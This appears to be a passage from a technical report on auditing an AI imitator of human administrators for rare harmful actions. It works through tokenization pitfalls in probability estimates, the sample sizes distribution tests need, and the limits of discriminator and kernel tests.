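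An auditor who samples from the imitator and reads the text automatically includes every encoding. When a text is too rare to sample, such as one exact command that deletes the backup, she calculates its probability instead. The usual calculation includes only the canonical encoding, so it gives her a lower limit on m, but a safety check needs an upper limit.

Adding up the probabilities of all of a text's encodings takes a lot of computation because a text of L characters can have up to 2^(L−1) encodings, one for each way to place the token boundaries. For a 30-character command that is up to 537 million, though real token lists allow fewer. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) arranges the encodings in a diagram with a node for each position in the text and an edge for each token, so that every path is one encoding. The paths are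 easy to count, but their probabilities are hard to add up because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the model has to evaluate each path separately.

Researchers therefore estimate the sum by *importance sampling*. They draw K encodings from some simpler distribution Q and calculate

m(s) ≈ (1/K) Σ m(t)/Q(t)

Dividing by Q corrects for how often Q draws each encoding. The estimate is right on average, but noisy if Q rarely draws the encodings that contribute most. Cao and Rimell (*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, 2021) used 128 encodings per document and found that only about five contributed much. Chirkova and colleagues used the model's own probabilities to choose among the possible splits of each word, which gives better draws but takes many more model evaluations than ordinary scoring.

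Summing over encodings changes average scores only slightly. Cao and Rimell trained a model on news, and summing lowered its perplexity by 0.3 percent on other news and by 1.9 percent on English scientific abstracts. Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, and usually found a difference of less than 0.5 percent in log-likelihood. But a small percentage difference in log-likelihood can correspond to a large ratio between probabilities. The last column of the table uses Chirkova and colleagues' average gaps to show the factor by which the canonical score understates the probability of a 100-character text.

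| Model and text | Gap in log-likelihood | Gap in bits per character | Factor over 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, tweets | 1.56% | 0.0307 | 8.4 |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.99% | 0.0204 | 4.1 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% | 0.0050 | 1.4 |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.98% | 0.0059 | 1.5 |
| BLOOM, Python code | 0.56% | 0.0029 | 1.2 |

Most of the gap comes from unusual words. For 90 percent of the words in Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 produced the canonical encoding more than 99.9 percent of the time. For 0.7 percent of them, such as "temnospondyls", it did so less than half the time. Vieira and colleagues give an extreme case, the opening of an encyclopedia article about the actor Robert Boulter. The canonical encoding had only 2.7 percent of the text's probability under GPT-2, and three other encodings were more likely. Scoring only the canonical encoding would understate the text's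 probability by a factor of about 37. The error is therefore likely to be largest for rare text, which is what an auditor of rare actions wants to score.

Vieira and colleagues also estimated Z, the total probability that a model gives to canonical sequences. Removing all other sequences and rescaling would reduce KL(human, imitator) by −log₂ Z bits per text, which is the same small penalty that −ln(1 − ε) describes for spurious actions. For six GPT-2 and Llama models, the reduction was between 0.8 and 2.0 bits, or at most about 1 percent of the log score. These reductions correspond to values of Z between 57 and 25 percent. For five of the six models, more than half of the texts they generate would contain at least one non-canonical pair of tokens, which is enough to make the whole text non-canonical. The numbers are approximate because the researchers' test for canonical pairs is sometimes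 wrong around spaces and punctuation.

An auditor can make a much larger error if she defines an action class by how a text begins. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored continuations of "natural language" with a small Llama model. "Processing" had a probability of 0.788, but "processin" had only 1.35 × 10^-5. Every text that begins with "processing" also begins with "processin", so the true probability of a text beginning with "processin" is at least 0.788. The canonical score leaves out nearly all of that probability because "processing" is a single token. To find the probability that the next command begins with certain letters, the auditor has to include tokens that extend past the last letter.

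### Prompts that end inside a token

Suppose a person types the letters A and B at random, each half the time, and the tokenizer merges AA into one token. In the tokenized text, the token A is never followed by another A, because the tokenizer would have merged them. An imitator that learns the token sequences perfectly will therefore give B a probability of one when a prompt ends with the token A, although the person would type A half the time. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) analyzes a two-letter source of this kind and finds the same bias in a model trained on tokenized text from a similar source.

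The same thing happens in the Llama model after "natural language processin". The next letter is obviously g, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.002, because the tokens for "process" and "in" never came before a g in its training data. If people type g 99.9 percent of the time in this context, the model gives all other continuations combined almost 1,000 times the probability that people do.

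English prompts are usually safe if they end with a complete word and no space. Code is riskier because its tokens often combine several punctuation marks. For six of the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined, more than half of the punctuation boundaries in code fell inside a token. In Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries fell inside a token.

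Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a text and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off inside a token. The correct continuation was typically about 1,000 times less probable than when the prompt stopped at the token boundary, and accuracy fell by 60 to 95 percent. Larger models did no better and often did worse. In one example, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had to repeat a Python function that began "def reverse_words(s)". Given everything up to the opening bracket, it closed the bracket immediately and left out the argument. A tool that completes administrators' commands could make the same kind of mistake whenever someone pauses in the middle of a file name.

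An imitator can also create an odd context for itself by producing a non-canonical sequence. Cao and Rimell measured the average loss (the negative log probability) on words that occur more than once in a news article. It was 4.19 at the first occurrence, 2.59 at a later one with the same split, and 16.69 at a later one with a different split, so the model predicted a repeated word poorly when its split changed. Consistent with this, Chatzi and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models typically kept using a non-canonical split once it had started. Non-canonical splits don't necessarily lead to strange text. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites recent evidence that language models are robust to heavily altered tokenization, though the 2026 study of different languages found that this robustness varies by language.

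### Tokens the imitator hardly knows

A token can be on the imitator's list but almost absent from its training data, for instance because the developer built the list from a different collection of text. The imitator represents each token by a set of learned numbers, and the numbers for an *undertrained token* may have changed little from their random starting values. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) covers how to find such tokens automatically. It is named after the best-known example, the username SolidGoldMagikarp.

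*Glitch tokens* are tokens that trigger unexpected and often wrong behavior in a model. If a ticket names a server whose name is a glitch token, the imitator may restart a different server, whereas a human administrator would read the name correctly. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) lists three ways to find these tokens. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, GlitchProber looks for abnormal activity in the model's middle layers, and GlitchMiner looks for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about what comes next.

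This part of the tail is unusually easy to test because the list of tokens is finite. GPT-2 has about 50,000, and an auditor could ask the imitator to repeat each one, though she couldn't try each in every context. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that leaves the model unchanged and splits the affected text into different tokens, a case where a non-canonical encoding is safer than the canonical one.

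### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Some imitators copy actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a car's front wheels. To use a language-model design, a developer can divide the range into bins and treat each bin as a token. With 256 equal bins between −30 and +30 degrees, each bin is about 0.234 degrees wide. If the car always steers to the middle of the chosen bin, it can't adjust the angle by less than that.

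The imitator puts all its probability on 256 exact angles, and a person's angle almost never equals any of them. If the auditor compares exact angles, the total variation distance is therefore one, and the imitator looks entirely wrong. This error comes from how the outputs are counted, as with the two versions of the German sentence, and the auditor can remove it by sorting the human angles into the imitator's 256 bins.

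Sorting steering angles into bins also hides real differences between them. With an even number of bins, zero lies on the boundary between two of them, so the car can't steer exactly straight. The smallest angles available are 0.117 degrees left and 0.117 degrees right. At 30 meters per second, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 meters that held either angle for two seconds would drift about 1.4 meters sideways. The imitator can avoid this drift by switching between the two angles many times a second, which keeps the car in its lane but is not how people steer.

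Bins of unequal width can distort the tail much more. Suppose the developer gives every bin the same number of recorded decisions, and the outermost bin on one side runs from 10 to 30 degrees. That bin holds 1/256 of the decisions, or about 0.4 percent, nearly all of them between 10 and 12 degrees. People exceed 15 degrees only once in a million decisions. An imitator that matches every bin's frequency perfectly but always steers to the middle of the bin will turn the wheels 20 degrees in 0.4 percent of its decisions. It overestimates the probability of steering more than 15 degrees by a factor of about 3,900, and comparing bin frequencies will not reveal the error. Drawing a recorded angle from within the bin would fix this example. Narrower outer bins would also help, but each would contain fewer human decisions to learn from.

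### What the corrections cost

For text, one correction is to allow only canonical token sequences. Vieira and colleagues prove that a byte-pair sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighboring tokens is canonical, so a sampler can check each candidate token against the previous one and exclude any that would form a noncanonical pair. Chatzi and colleagues report that their version runs about as fast as ordinary sampling and performs about as well.

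This local rule changes the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. If 20 percent of the probability at some step is non-canonical, rescaling multiplies the other tokens' probabilities by 1.25, so texts that pass through such steps become more likely relative to texts that don't. To avoid this, the developer can generate whole texts and discard the non-canonical ones, which takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about two to four for the six models. Sampling exactly from the same distribution token by token would require summing over all possible continuations. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that for models in general, the calculation behind exact sampling is #P-hard even under a condition as simple as a fixed length. It is therefore at least as hard as a family of counting problems with no known efficient method.

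Vieira and colleagues prove that both the local and the exact rule can only improve the fit to human token sequences. But neither rule returns the deleted probability to the texts it came from. The Robert Boulter text would keep 2.7 percent of its probability, which rescaling would raise to at most about 11 percent, so a real but unusual text would become roughly nine times rarer. The rules also don't remove harmful commands, because these have canonical encodings like any other text.

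Another correction converts the model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. (A byte is a unit of stored text, and a character takes one to four.) *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) does this with ByteSampler, which collects all the token sequences that could cover the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the prompt's end. This preserves the model's distribution over text, except for the probability on invalid token sequences. In Xu and colleagues' repetition task, ByteSampler raised accuracy to 100 percent. An older and simpler method, *token healing*, removes the prompt's last token and makes the model write that text again. Its results were mixed. ByteSampler has to keep track of several token sequences at once, and it doesn't correct the imitator's mistakes about what people do.

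A developer can also train a model on bytes instead of tokens. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024), this makes sequences much longer, and such models still performed worse than the best tokenized ones at the time. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a model with 27 billion parameters to bytes. Each token became about four bytes, so the model makes about four times as many choices. If it had a spurious share of 10^-4 at every byte, its risk over text equivalent to 1,000 tokens would be 33 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for a tokenized model with that share per token.

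When the converted model always chose the most probable byte, 34 of its 198 responses to science questions ran to the limit of 16,384 bytes without reaching an answer, which never happened with the original. With rules that forced it to finish, it answered 120 questions correctly, compared with 170 for the original. Models that write bytes can also stop partway through a character, leaving invalid text. Tokenized models can do this too, since some tokens contain only part of a character. Vieira and colleagues warn that common software hides these errors, so an auditor should inspect the raw bytes as well as the displayed text.

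## How many samples does a general equality test need?

The auditor's tests so far check either a class she named in advance or a single total, such as the imitator's probability on unseen actions. Both can miss an error in a class she didn't think of. A general equality test compares the imitator's distribution with the human one over every possible outcome, so she doesn't have to name a class in advance.

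Suppose there are k possible outcomes. In *closeness testing*, both distributions are unknown and the auditor has only samples from each. In *identity testing*, she knows one distribution exactly and has samples from the other. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) uses the standard definition of success. A test must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the distributions are equal, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if their total variation distance is at least ε. For distances in between, it may give either answer. The 2/3 is arbitrary because the auditor can raise it by repeating the test and taking the majority answer.

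The obvious method is to estimate every probability and compare the estimates, which takes about k/ε² samples. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, showed that a test can manage with far fewer samples than there are outcomes. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, then settled how many closeness testing takes:

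max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε²)

Identity testing needs about k^(1/2)/ε² samples, up to a constant factor. Some test succeeds with a fixed multiple of this number, and no test can succeed with far fewer.

### Counting repeats

Suppose handling a support ticket comes down to 50 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to notify the customer and whether to keep the old backup. An outcome is a complete set of answers, so there are k = 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, possible outcomes. For simplicity, every ticket starts from the same situation. The company logs a million tickets a year.

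Suppose an imitator gives every outcome the same probability, 1/k, and people match it. A record of n human tickets contains about n²/2 pairs, and the two tickets in a pair are identical with probability 1/k. (The birthday problem uses the same count to show that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday.) A million tickets would contain 0.0004 identical pairs on average, so the auditor would almost certainly see a million different outcomes. The same is true if people use only half of the outcomes, chosen without any pattern, even though their total variation distance from the imitator is then 0.5. She can't distinguish the two cases until outcomes start to repeat, which takes about √k, or 34 million, tickets.

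Smaller differences take longer to show up in the repeats. The probability that two human tickets are identical is

Σ h(a)² = 1/k + Σ [h(a) − 1/k]²

If the distance is ε, the absolute differences add up to 2ε, and their squares add up to at least 4ε²/k. The record therefore contains, on average, at least 2ε²n²/k more identical pairs than it would if people matched the imitator. Chance variation in the number of pairs is about n/√(2k). The excess is larger than this variation once n exceeds roughly √k/(3ε²), which matches the identity bound except for the constant.

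In closeness testing, the auditor doesn't know either distribution, so Batu and colleagues compare repeats within the human sample, within the imitator's sample, and between the two. If the distributions are equal, all three kinds of repeats are equally likely. But common outcomes repeat so often that chance variation in their repeats hides differences in the rare ones, so Batu and colleagues compare the common outcomes directly and use repeats only for the rest.

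Chan and colleagues found that a single formula does better. If outcome a appears X times in the human sample and Y times in an equally large sample from the imitator, it contributes

[(X − Y)² − X − Y]/(X + Y)

and the test rejects if the total over all outcomes is too high. An outcome that appears twice in one sample and never in the other contributes +1. One that appears once in each contributes −1. An outcome that appears only once in the two samples together contributes exactly zero. In the running example, a million decisions sampled from the imitator would include about one deletion of the only backup, and that one deletion would have no effect on the result.

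### Two sources that differ only in rare outcomes

Chan and colleagues prove their lower bound with a pair of distributions that differ only in their rare outcomes. People and the imitator give the same probabilities to a set of common outcomes, which together have probability 1 − ε. Each divides the remaining ε evenly among its own set of k/4 rare outcomes. The two sets don't overlap, so the imitator misses every rare action that people take and takes only rare actions that people never do.

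The auditor can detect a difference because rare outcomes never match between the samples. If the distributions were equal, there would be about 4ε²n²/k such matches. But common outcomes also produce matches, and if each has probability b, the number of these matches varies by about n√b. The auditor can therefore detect the missing matches only when n reaches about k√b/(4ε²). A larger b makes the difference harder to detect, until each common outcome appears several times and the auditor can recognize and exclude it. The worst case is b = ε^(4/3)/k^(2/3), and substituting it gives the closeness bound.

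For the tickets with ε = 0.1, there are about 210 billion common outcomes, each with a probability of about 4 × 10^-12. One in ten of the imitator's tickets is spurious, but the auditor would need on the order of 200 billion samples from each side to detect this.

If she knew the imitator's probabilities, she could probably tell this pair apart with 30 tickets, because one human ticket in ten would show an outcome that the imitator gives probability zero. But this helps only when the imitator leaves out things people do. If the imitator instead spreads its probability evenly over all k outcomes and people never use a tenth of them, every human ticket is something the imitator might do. The only sign of a difference is then that human tickets repeat slightly more often than the imitator's would. By the same arithmetic as before, she would need about √(2k)/ε tickets, or 470 million.

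### What a pass is worth

The table applies the bounds to the tickets, leaving out the unknown constants.

| Method | Samples for ε = 0.1 | Samples for ε = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating every probability | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Closeness test | 2.3 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^19 |
| Identity test | 3.4 × 10^9 | 3.4 × 10^19 |

At a million tickets a year, the identity test takes 3,400 years for ε = 0.1 and the closeness test takes 230,000 years. For ε = 10^-6, both take 34 trillion years. The two times are the same because the second term in the closeness bound is larger whenever ε is below k^(-1/4), about 1.7 × 10^-4 here. Below that value, knowing the imitator's probabilities reduces the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor.

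The company would learn little about backup deletions even if it ran the test for 34 trillion years. An imitator that overestimates their probability a thousandfold could be at a total variation distance of only 0.999 × 10^-6, which is just under ε, so the test could accept it. Even an imitator with an infinite ratio, which sometimes deletes backups when humans never do, could pass. Counting deletions would reveal the thousandfold error after about three million tickets, whatever k is.

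A second problem with equality as a standard is that no trained imitator equals the human distribution exactly, so a test with enough data would reject all of them, including excellent ones. Batu and colleagues' acceptance guarantee covers small differences, but for the tickets with ε = 0.1 it extends only to a total variation distance of about 2 × 10^-8. The auditor would prefer a *tolerant test*, which accepts any imitator within one distance of the human distribution and rejects any beyond a larger one. Chan and colleagues cite a proof that tolerant testing takes about k/log k samples even when both distances are fixed. For the tickets, that is about 3 × 10^13 samples, or 30 million years of records.

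### Access to probabilities

All of this changes if both sides can state their probabilities. Canonne and Rubinfeld studied tests that can draw samples and also look up the exact probability of any outcome. The distance is then an average that the auditor can estimate directly:

total variation distance = average of max(0, 1 − h(a)/m(a)), with a drawn from the imitator

She samples an outcome from the imitator, looks up both probabilities and calculates the term, which is always between zero and one. It is zero when the imitator doesn't overestimate the outcome, and one when the outcome is spurious. An average of n such terms is within γ of the true distance except with probability at most 2e^(−2γ²n), so 185 samples are enough for a margin of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on k. The estimate takes about 1/ε² samples, and Canonne and Rubinfeld prove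 that no method can do substantially better. The estimate also tolerates small percentage errors in the probabilities.

Testing for exact equality takes even fewer samples. If the distance between the two distributions is ε, at least a share ε of the imitator's samples are outcomes whose probability it overestimates, and one such sample is enough to prove that the distributions differ. About 3/ε samples will probably include one, so even for ε = 10^-6, three million samples would be enough.

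Canonne and Rubinfeld had large databases in mind, where someone has already counted how often each item occurs. An auditor can also get probabilities from an imitator, though for text she has to add up the probabilities of the different encodings. People can't report their own probabilities. If they could, the auditor would ask for the probability of deleting the only backup and wouldn't need a general equality test.

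If she has the imitator's probabilities but not the humans', she is back to identity testing, which needs √k/ε² human samples. She can get the same saving by drawing many samples from the imitator instead. According to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016), drawing a hundred times as many imitator samples cuts the number of human samples needed by a factor of ten, down to a minimum of √k/ε². For the tickets with ε = 0.1, that minimum is 3.4 billion human samples, and reaching it takes about k, or 10^15, imitator samples.

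*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) applies this one-sided access in practice. Its tool, Anubis, takes a set of computer programs from an unknown source and tests whether a given language model wrote them. Anubis sorts these programs, along with fresh samples from the model, into buckets by the probability the model gives them. Each bucket covers a factor of two in probability. Anubis then compares the two sets by how many programs fall in each bucket and how often individual programs repeat within a bucket.

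The researchers used 164 Python exercises and up to 2,000 programs for each, written by three models with one to three billion parameters. Anubis had to tell sets that came mostly from the target model from sets that came mostly from another. When the shares differed by at least 70 percentage points, it ranked a set mostly from the target model above one mostly from the other more than 90 percent of the time. This is far fewer samples than the theory requires, because the theory covers even the pair of sources that is hardest to tell apart, and these sources were evidently easier. But the differences in this report's running example are much smaller than 70 percentage points, and Anubis makes little use of the tail. It puts the least probable programs, up to 5 percent of the samples, into a leftover bucket, and the algorithm it is based on doesn't compare the programs inside that bucket with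 each other.

### Lopsided distributions

The bound √k/ε² is for the hardest case, in which the known distribution is spread evenly over all k outcomes. Real behavior is much more concentrated. An *instance-optimal* test takes only as many samples as the particular known distribution requires. Diakonikolas and Kane credit the first one to Valiant and Valiant, and give a simpler test that needs, up to logarithmic factors,

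[Σ m(a)^(2/3)]^(3/2)/ε²

samples. When every m(a) is 1/k, the numerator is √k, as before. Suppose instead that the imitator makes each of the 50 choices independently and favors one answer. The first column of the table gives the probabilities of the two answers.

| Each choice | Numerator | Samples for ε = 0.1 | Samples for ε = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.4 × 10^7 | 3.4 billion | 3.4 × 10^19 |
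| 90/10 | 3.1 × 10^4 | 3.1 million | 3.1 × 10^16 |
| 99/1 | 19 | 1,900 | 1.9 × 10^13 |

In the last row, 60 percent of the imitator's tickets have the same 50 answers, and the auditor can compare the imitator with people using a single day's tickets. She doesn't have to assume that people also make their choices independently, because the test works for any human distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane also give a version for two unknown distributions, which sets its sample size as it runs.

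This makes general tests practical for ordinary errors, and an auditor who can run one at ε = 0.1 should do so. It helps much less in the tail. The numerator can fall from 34 million to 19, but ε² remains in the denominator, so at ε = 10^-6 testing even the most predictable imitator in the table would take 19 million years.

### Strings of any length

An administrator can type any number of commands in a real session, not just 50, so the number of possible sessions is infinite and the bounds in terms of k don't apply directly. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) gets around this by assuming that the known distribution comes from a *weighted automaton*, a machine with finitely many states and a weight for each move between them. Equivalently, one can build the distribution from single symbols by choosing at random between alternatives, joining pieces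 together, and repeating a piece with a fixed chance of stopping after each repetition. In such a distribution, the probability of very long strings falls exponentially with length.

The test uses the structure to find a length θ beyond which the known distribution has less than ε/3 of its probability. It discards longer samples and runs a tolerant test on what is left, with k = |Σ|^(θ+1), where |Σ| is the number of symbols. The stated cost is about √k/ε² + k/log k samples. (Here ε is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.)

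Suppose there are ten commands and a session ends with probability one half after each command. For ε = 0.1, a length of five is enough, k is a million, and the formula gives about 170,000 sessions. If a session ends with probability one tenth instead, the length rises to 33, k to 10^34, and the number of sessions to about 10^32. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, k exceeds 10^18 at a length of only three. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their method is practical only for small alphabets and distributions that decay quickly.

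A follow-up paper, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to apply the test to language models. The method rewrites a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the design behind current models, as a network that reads one token at a time, and then approximates this network with a weighted automaton. The approximation starts from a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would have about 6 × 10^18 entries even if beginnings and endings were limited to two tokens each. The researchers say the table's size has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

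The main theorem on testing in the 2026 paper also needs correcting. Under the theorem, the test accepts at every distance below ε and rejects at every distance above it. No test with a finite sample can do this, because two sources just on either side of ε produce almost the same data. The 2025 algorithm, by contrast, allows either answer at distances between ε and 5ε/3.

For an auditor of rare actions, the assumed structure is a bigger concern than the number of samples. The 2025 paper proves that mixtures of very simple automata can come arbitrarily close to any distribution over strings in total variation. They can't always do so in KL divergence, because their probabilities fall exponentially with length, while those in the original distribution may fall much more slowly. An auditor could therefore replace an imitator with an automaton that is almost identical in total variation but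 gives long, unusual sessions far too little probability. If she then tested the administrators against the automaton, she would be using the wrong probabilities for those sessions.

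## What can a trained discriminator detect?

The general equality tests only check whether two outcomes are identical. A *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell human actions from the imitator's, can also use features that different outcomes share. If the imitator rarely asks customers for confirmation, a discriminator can learn this from a few hundred tickets, even if no two tickets are alike.

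Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to turn a discriminator into a statistical test:

1. Collect equal numbers of human and imitator decisions, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that a decision came from a person.
4. Use the classifier to guess the source of each decision in the test set, and calculate its accuracy.
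5. Compare the accuracy with chance. If people and the imitator behave identically, the guesses are no better than coin flips, so the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution with probability one half.

The test set needs new examples because a flexible classifier can memorize its training examples, and could then separate even two samples from the same source. For the administrators, each example is a context and the action taken in it. The auditor should draw the human and imitator examples from the same stream of work, keep each person's decisions in either the training set or the test set, and convert everything to plain text so that unusual token splits don't reveal which examples came from the imitator.

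After a rejection, she can look at the decisions the classifier was most confident about to see where the difference lies, which may be far from the tail. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to distinguish a normal distribution from a Student distribution, which has much heavier tails, after giving both the same mean and variance. They remark that a test must focus on the peaks to tell them apart. *ASK-NN*, a 2026 paper on detecting changes in text, found that most tests could separate human writing from GPT-4's with moderately large samples. This shows that GPT-4 writes differently from people, but not whether its rarest outputs are wrong.

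### How accurate the best discriminator can be

Suppose half the decisions come from people and half from the imitator. If the action is a, the probability that a person took it is

D(a) = h(a)/[h(a) + m(a)]

The best discriminator guesses "human" when h(a) is larger than m(a) and "imitator" when it is smaller. The probability that it is right is

½ Σ max[h(a), m(a)] = ½ + ε/2

This follows because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their absolute difference, and the total variation distance ε is half the sum of the absolute differences.

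If the imitator puts 10^-6 on spurious actions and otherwise matches people, the best possible accuracy is 50.00005 percent, an advantage over chance of 5 in 10 million. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of their test. With N test examples, a true accuracy of ½ + δ and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it is

Φ[(δ√N − 0.82)/√(¼ − δ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows how many test examples this requires for 90 percent power.

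| Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 850 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 86,000 |
| 10^-6 | 50.00005% | 8.6 trillion |

These numbers are for an auditor who already has the best discriminator. Learning it can take far more data, because the worst-case bounds for equality tests also apply to classifiers. In the last row, half the examples are human, so she would need about four million years of the company's logs. With a million test examples, the test would reject this imitator 5.01 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a perfect one.

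Much of the required sample size comes from using accuracy as the measure. In the last row, the best discriminator labels only spurious actions "imitator" and everything else "human", so its accuracy depends mainly on how many human decisions happened to land in the test set. The auditor can instead count how often it labels actions from each source "imitator", which lowers the requirement back to about three million human decisions. But she could have made the same count without a classifier if she had thought of checking that class of actions.

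Finding the class is the hard part. A million imitator decisions in the training set include about one deletion of the only backup. If the imitator is otherwise good, they also include about 20,000 other commands that occur once, and the human record includes about as many. A classifier cannot learn from the labels alone to treat the deletion differently from the rest.

An auditor can measure how sensitive her discriminator is by planting errors. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) does this for several tests by changing one of two data sets by a known amount, running the test 400 times and counting the rejections. The auditor could split a million human decisions in half and plant backup deletions in one half at a rate of 10^-6. In 61 percent of runs, no deletion would be planted, and the test could only reject by false alarm. The test's power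 therefore can't exceed about 42 percent, however good the discriminator is.

### Kernel tests

Another approach replaces the trained classifier with a *kernel*, a fixed function that measures how similar two outputs are. The auditor calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, from average similarities:

MMD² = (similarity within the human sample) + (similarity within the imitator's sample) − 2 × (similarity between the samples)

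If the distributions are equal, the true value is zero. To find out whether chance could explain a positive estimate, she shuffles the source labels many times and recalculates the estimate each time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this test to check whether commercial services were running the language models they advertised. Their kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Each test used 25 prompts, an average of ten samples per prompt, and texts of up to 50 tokens. The median power was 77.4 percent against versions of a model that had been compressed or carried a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal, but power was much lower against the mildest compression. The test flagged 11 of 31 services. A test using the same formula as Chan and colleagues' closeness test needed more samples because it looks for exact repeats, which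 are rare in long texts.

The kernel that Gao and colleagues used cannot detect some differences. Suppose people type "delete old" half the time and "keep new" the other half, while the imitator splits evenly between "keep old" and "delete new". People and the imitator use each word equally often in each position, so the discrepancy is zero, even though they never type the same command. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough data, but Gao and colleagues warn that these kernels may have little power with small samples.

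Rare differences are hard to detect with any fixed kernel. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed the outputs of a large model with those of its compressed version. When the compressed version supplied 20 percent of the outputs, the kernel test's power fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20 percent even without mixing.

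If a share λ of the outputs comes from another source, MMD² is λ² times what it would be if all of them did. A 20 percent share therefore gives 4 percent of the full value, and a share of 10^-6 gives 10^-12 of it. With n samples, the chance variation in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so detecting a 10^-6 share takes roughly a trillion times as many samples as detecting a complete substitution.

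Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize compressed models, and their accuracy was always between 48 and 52 percent. Earlier classifiers of the same design had told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Compression may still have changed the distribution, because with 1,000 test texts from each version, even the best possible discriminator would reach 90 percent power only if the total variation distance were at least about 0.065.

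### Concentrating on suspicious actions

Training the discriminator only on suspicious decisions, such as deletions of the only backup, doesn't work because the human record contains none. The auditor can get as many deletions as needed from the imitator, since a billion samples contain about 1,000. But a classifier trained on 1,000 imitator deletions and no human ones will learn to label every deletion "imitator", even if the imitator is perfect.

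Even with a few human examples, adding many more imitator examples helps very little. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that when one of the two labels is rare, the error in a logistic regression's estimates shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rare examples, regardless of the total number of examples. It may be possible to discard most of the common examples without losing any precision, and duplicating the rare ones can reduce precision.

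Among suspicious actions, human examples are rarer than imitator examples. In the simplest case, the auditor estimates one ratio for a whole class from k human examples and j imitator examples, and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √(1/k + 1/j). With unlimited imitator examples, the standard error falls to 1/√k. For the password emails, ten human examples leave the ratio uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Counting gave a similar range, and the classifier can't do much better because it has the same ten examples.

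The auditor can get more human examples by widening the region. Suppose the administrators deleted something 5,000 times during the year. A discriminator could learn from those decisions that people nearly always check for another copy first, and then flag the imitator's unchecked deletions, even if the auditor had never thought of them. Flagging also pools many rare errors into one class. If the imitator takes flagged actions in one decision out of 10,000, the auditor needs only 30,000 fresh human decisions without a flag to show that it overestimates how often people take those actions. The rule of three is valid here because training fixed the class before she looked at the fresh decisions.

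Flagging a class of actions to test is probably the best use of a discriminator in an audit, but the result applies only to the class as a whole. For example, an auditor who proves that the imitator makes too many unchecked deletions still doesn't know the ratio of imitator to human probability for deleting the only backup.

### Ratios where people left no data

In principle, a discriminator provides the overestimation ratio for every action, with no need to define classes:

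m(a)/h(a) = [1 − D(a)]/D(a)

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a test on this relation between a classifier's odds and the ratio of the two probabilities. If the samples differ in size, a known constant corrects for the difference. For the backups, D should be 1/1,001, which gives the true ratio of 1,000.

D is hard to learn. If the classifier can't distinguish k human examples from j imitator examples, its training loss is lowest when it gives them all D = k/(k + j). With no human examples, D is zero and the estimated ratio is infinite, whether people delete backups once in a billion decisions or never. The same happens for every legitimate new command that appears only in the imitator's sample, so the estimate would wrongly flag even a perfect imitator.

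*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the problem with two bell curves that barely overlap. Suppose they are centered at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of their ratio is then a straight line with a slope of 6. But 100 points from each curve will usually separate perfectly, so a classifier can keep improving its training score by making the slope steeper without limit. In practice, the slope stays finite because training stops or the developer penalizes large weights. The reported ratio then depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is, much as the false certificates for the backups depended on the choice of prior.

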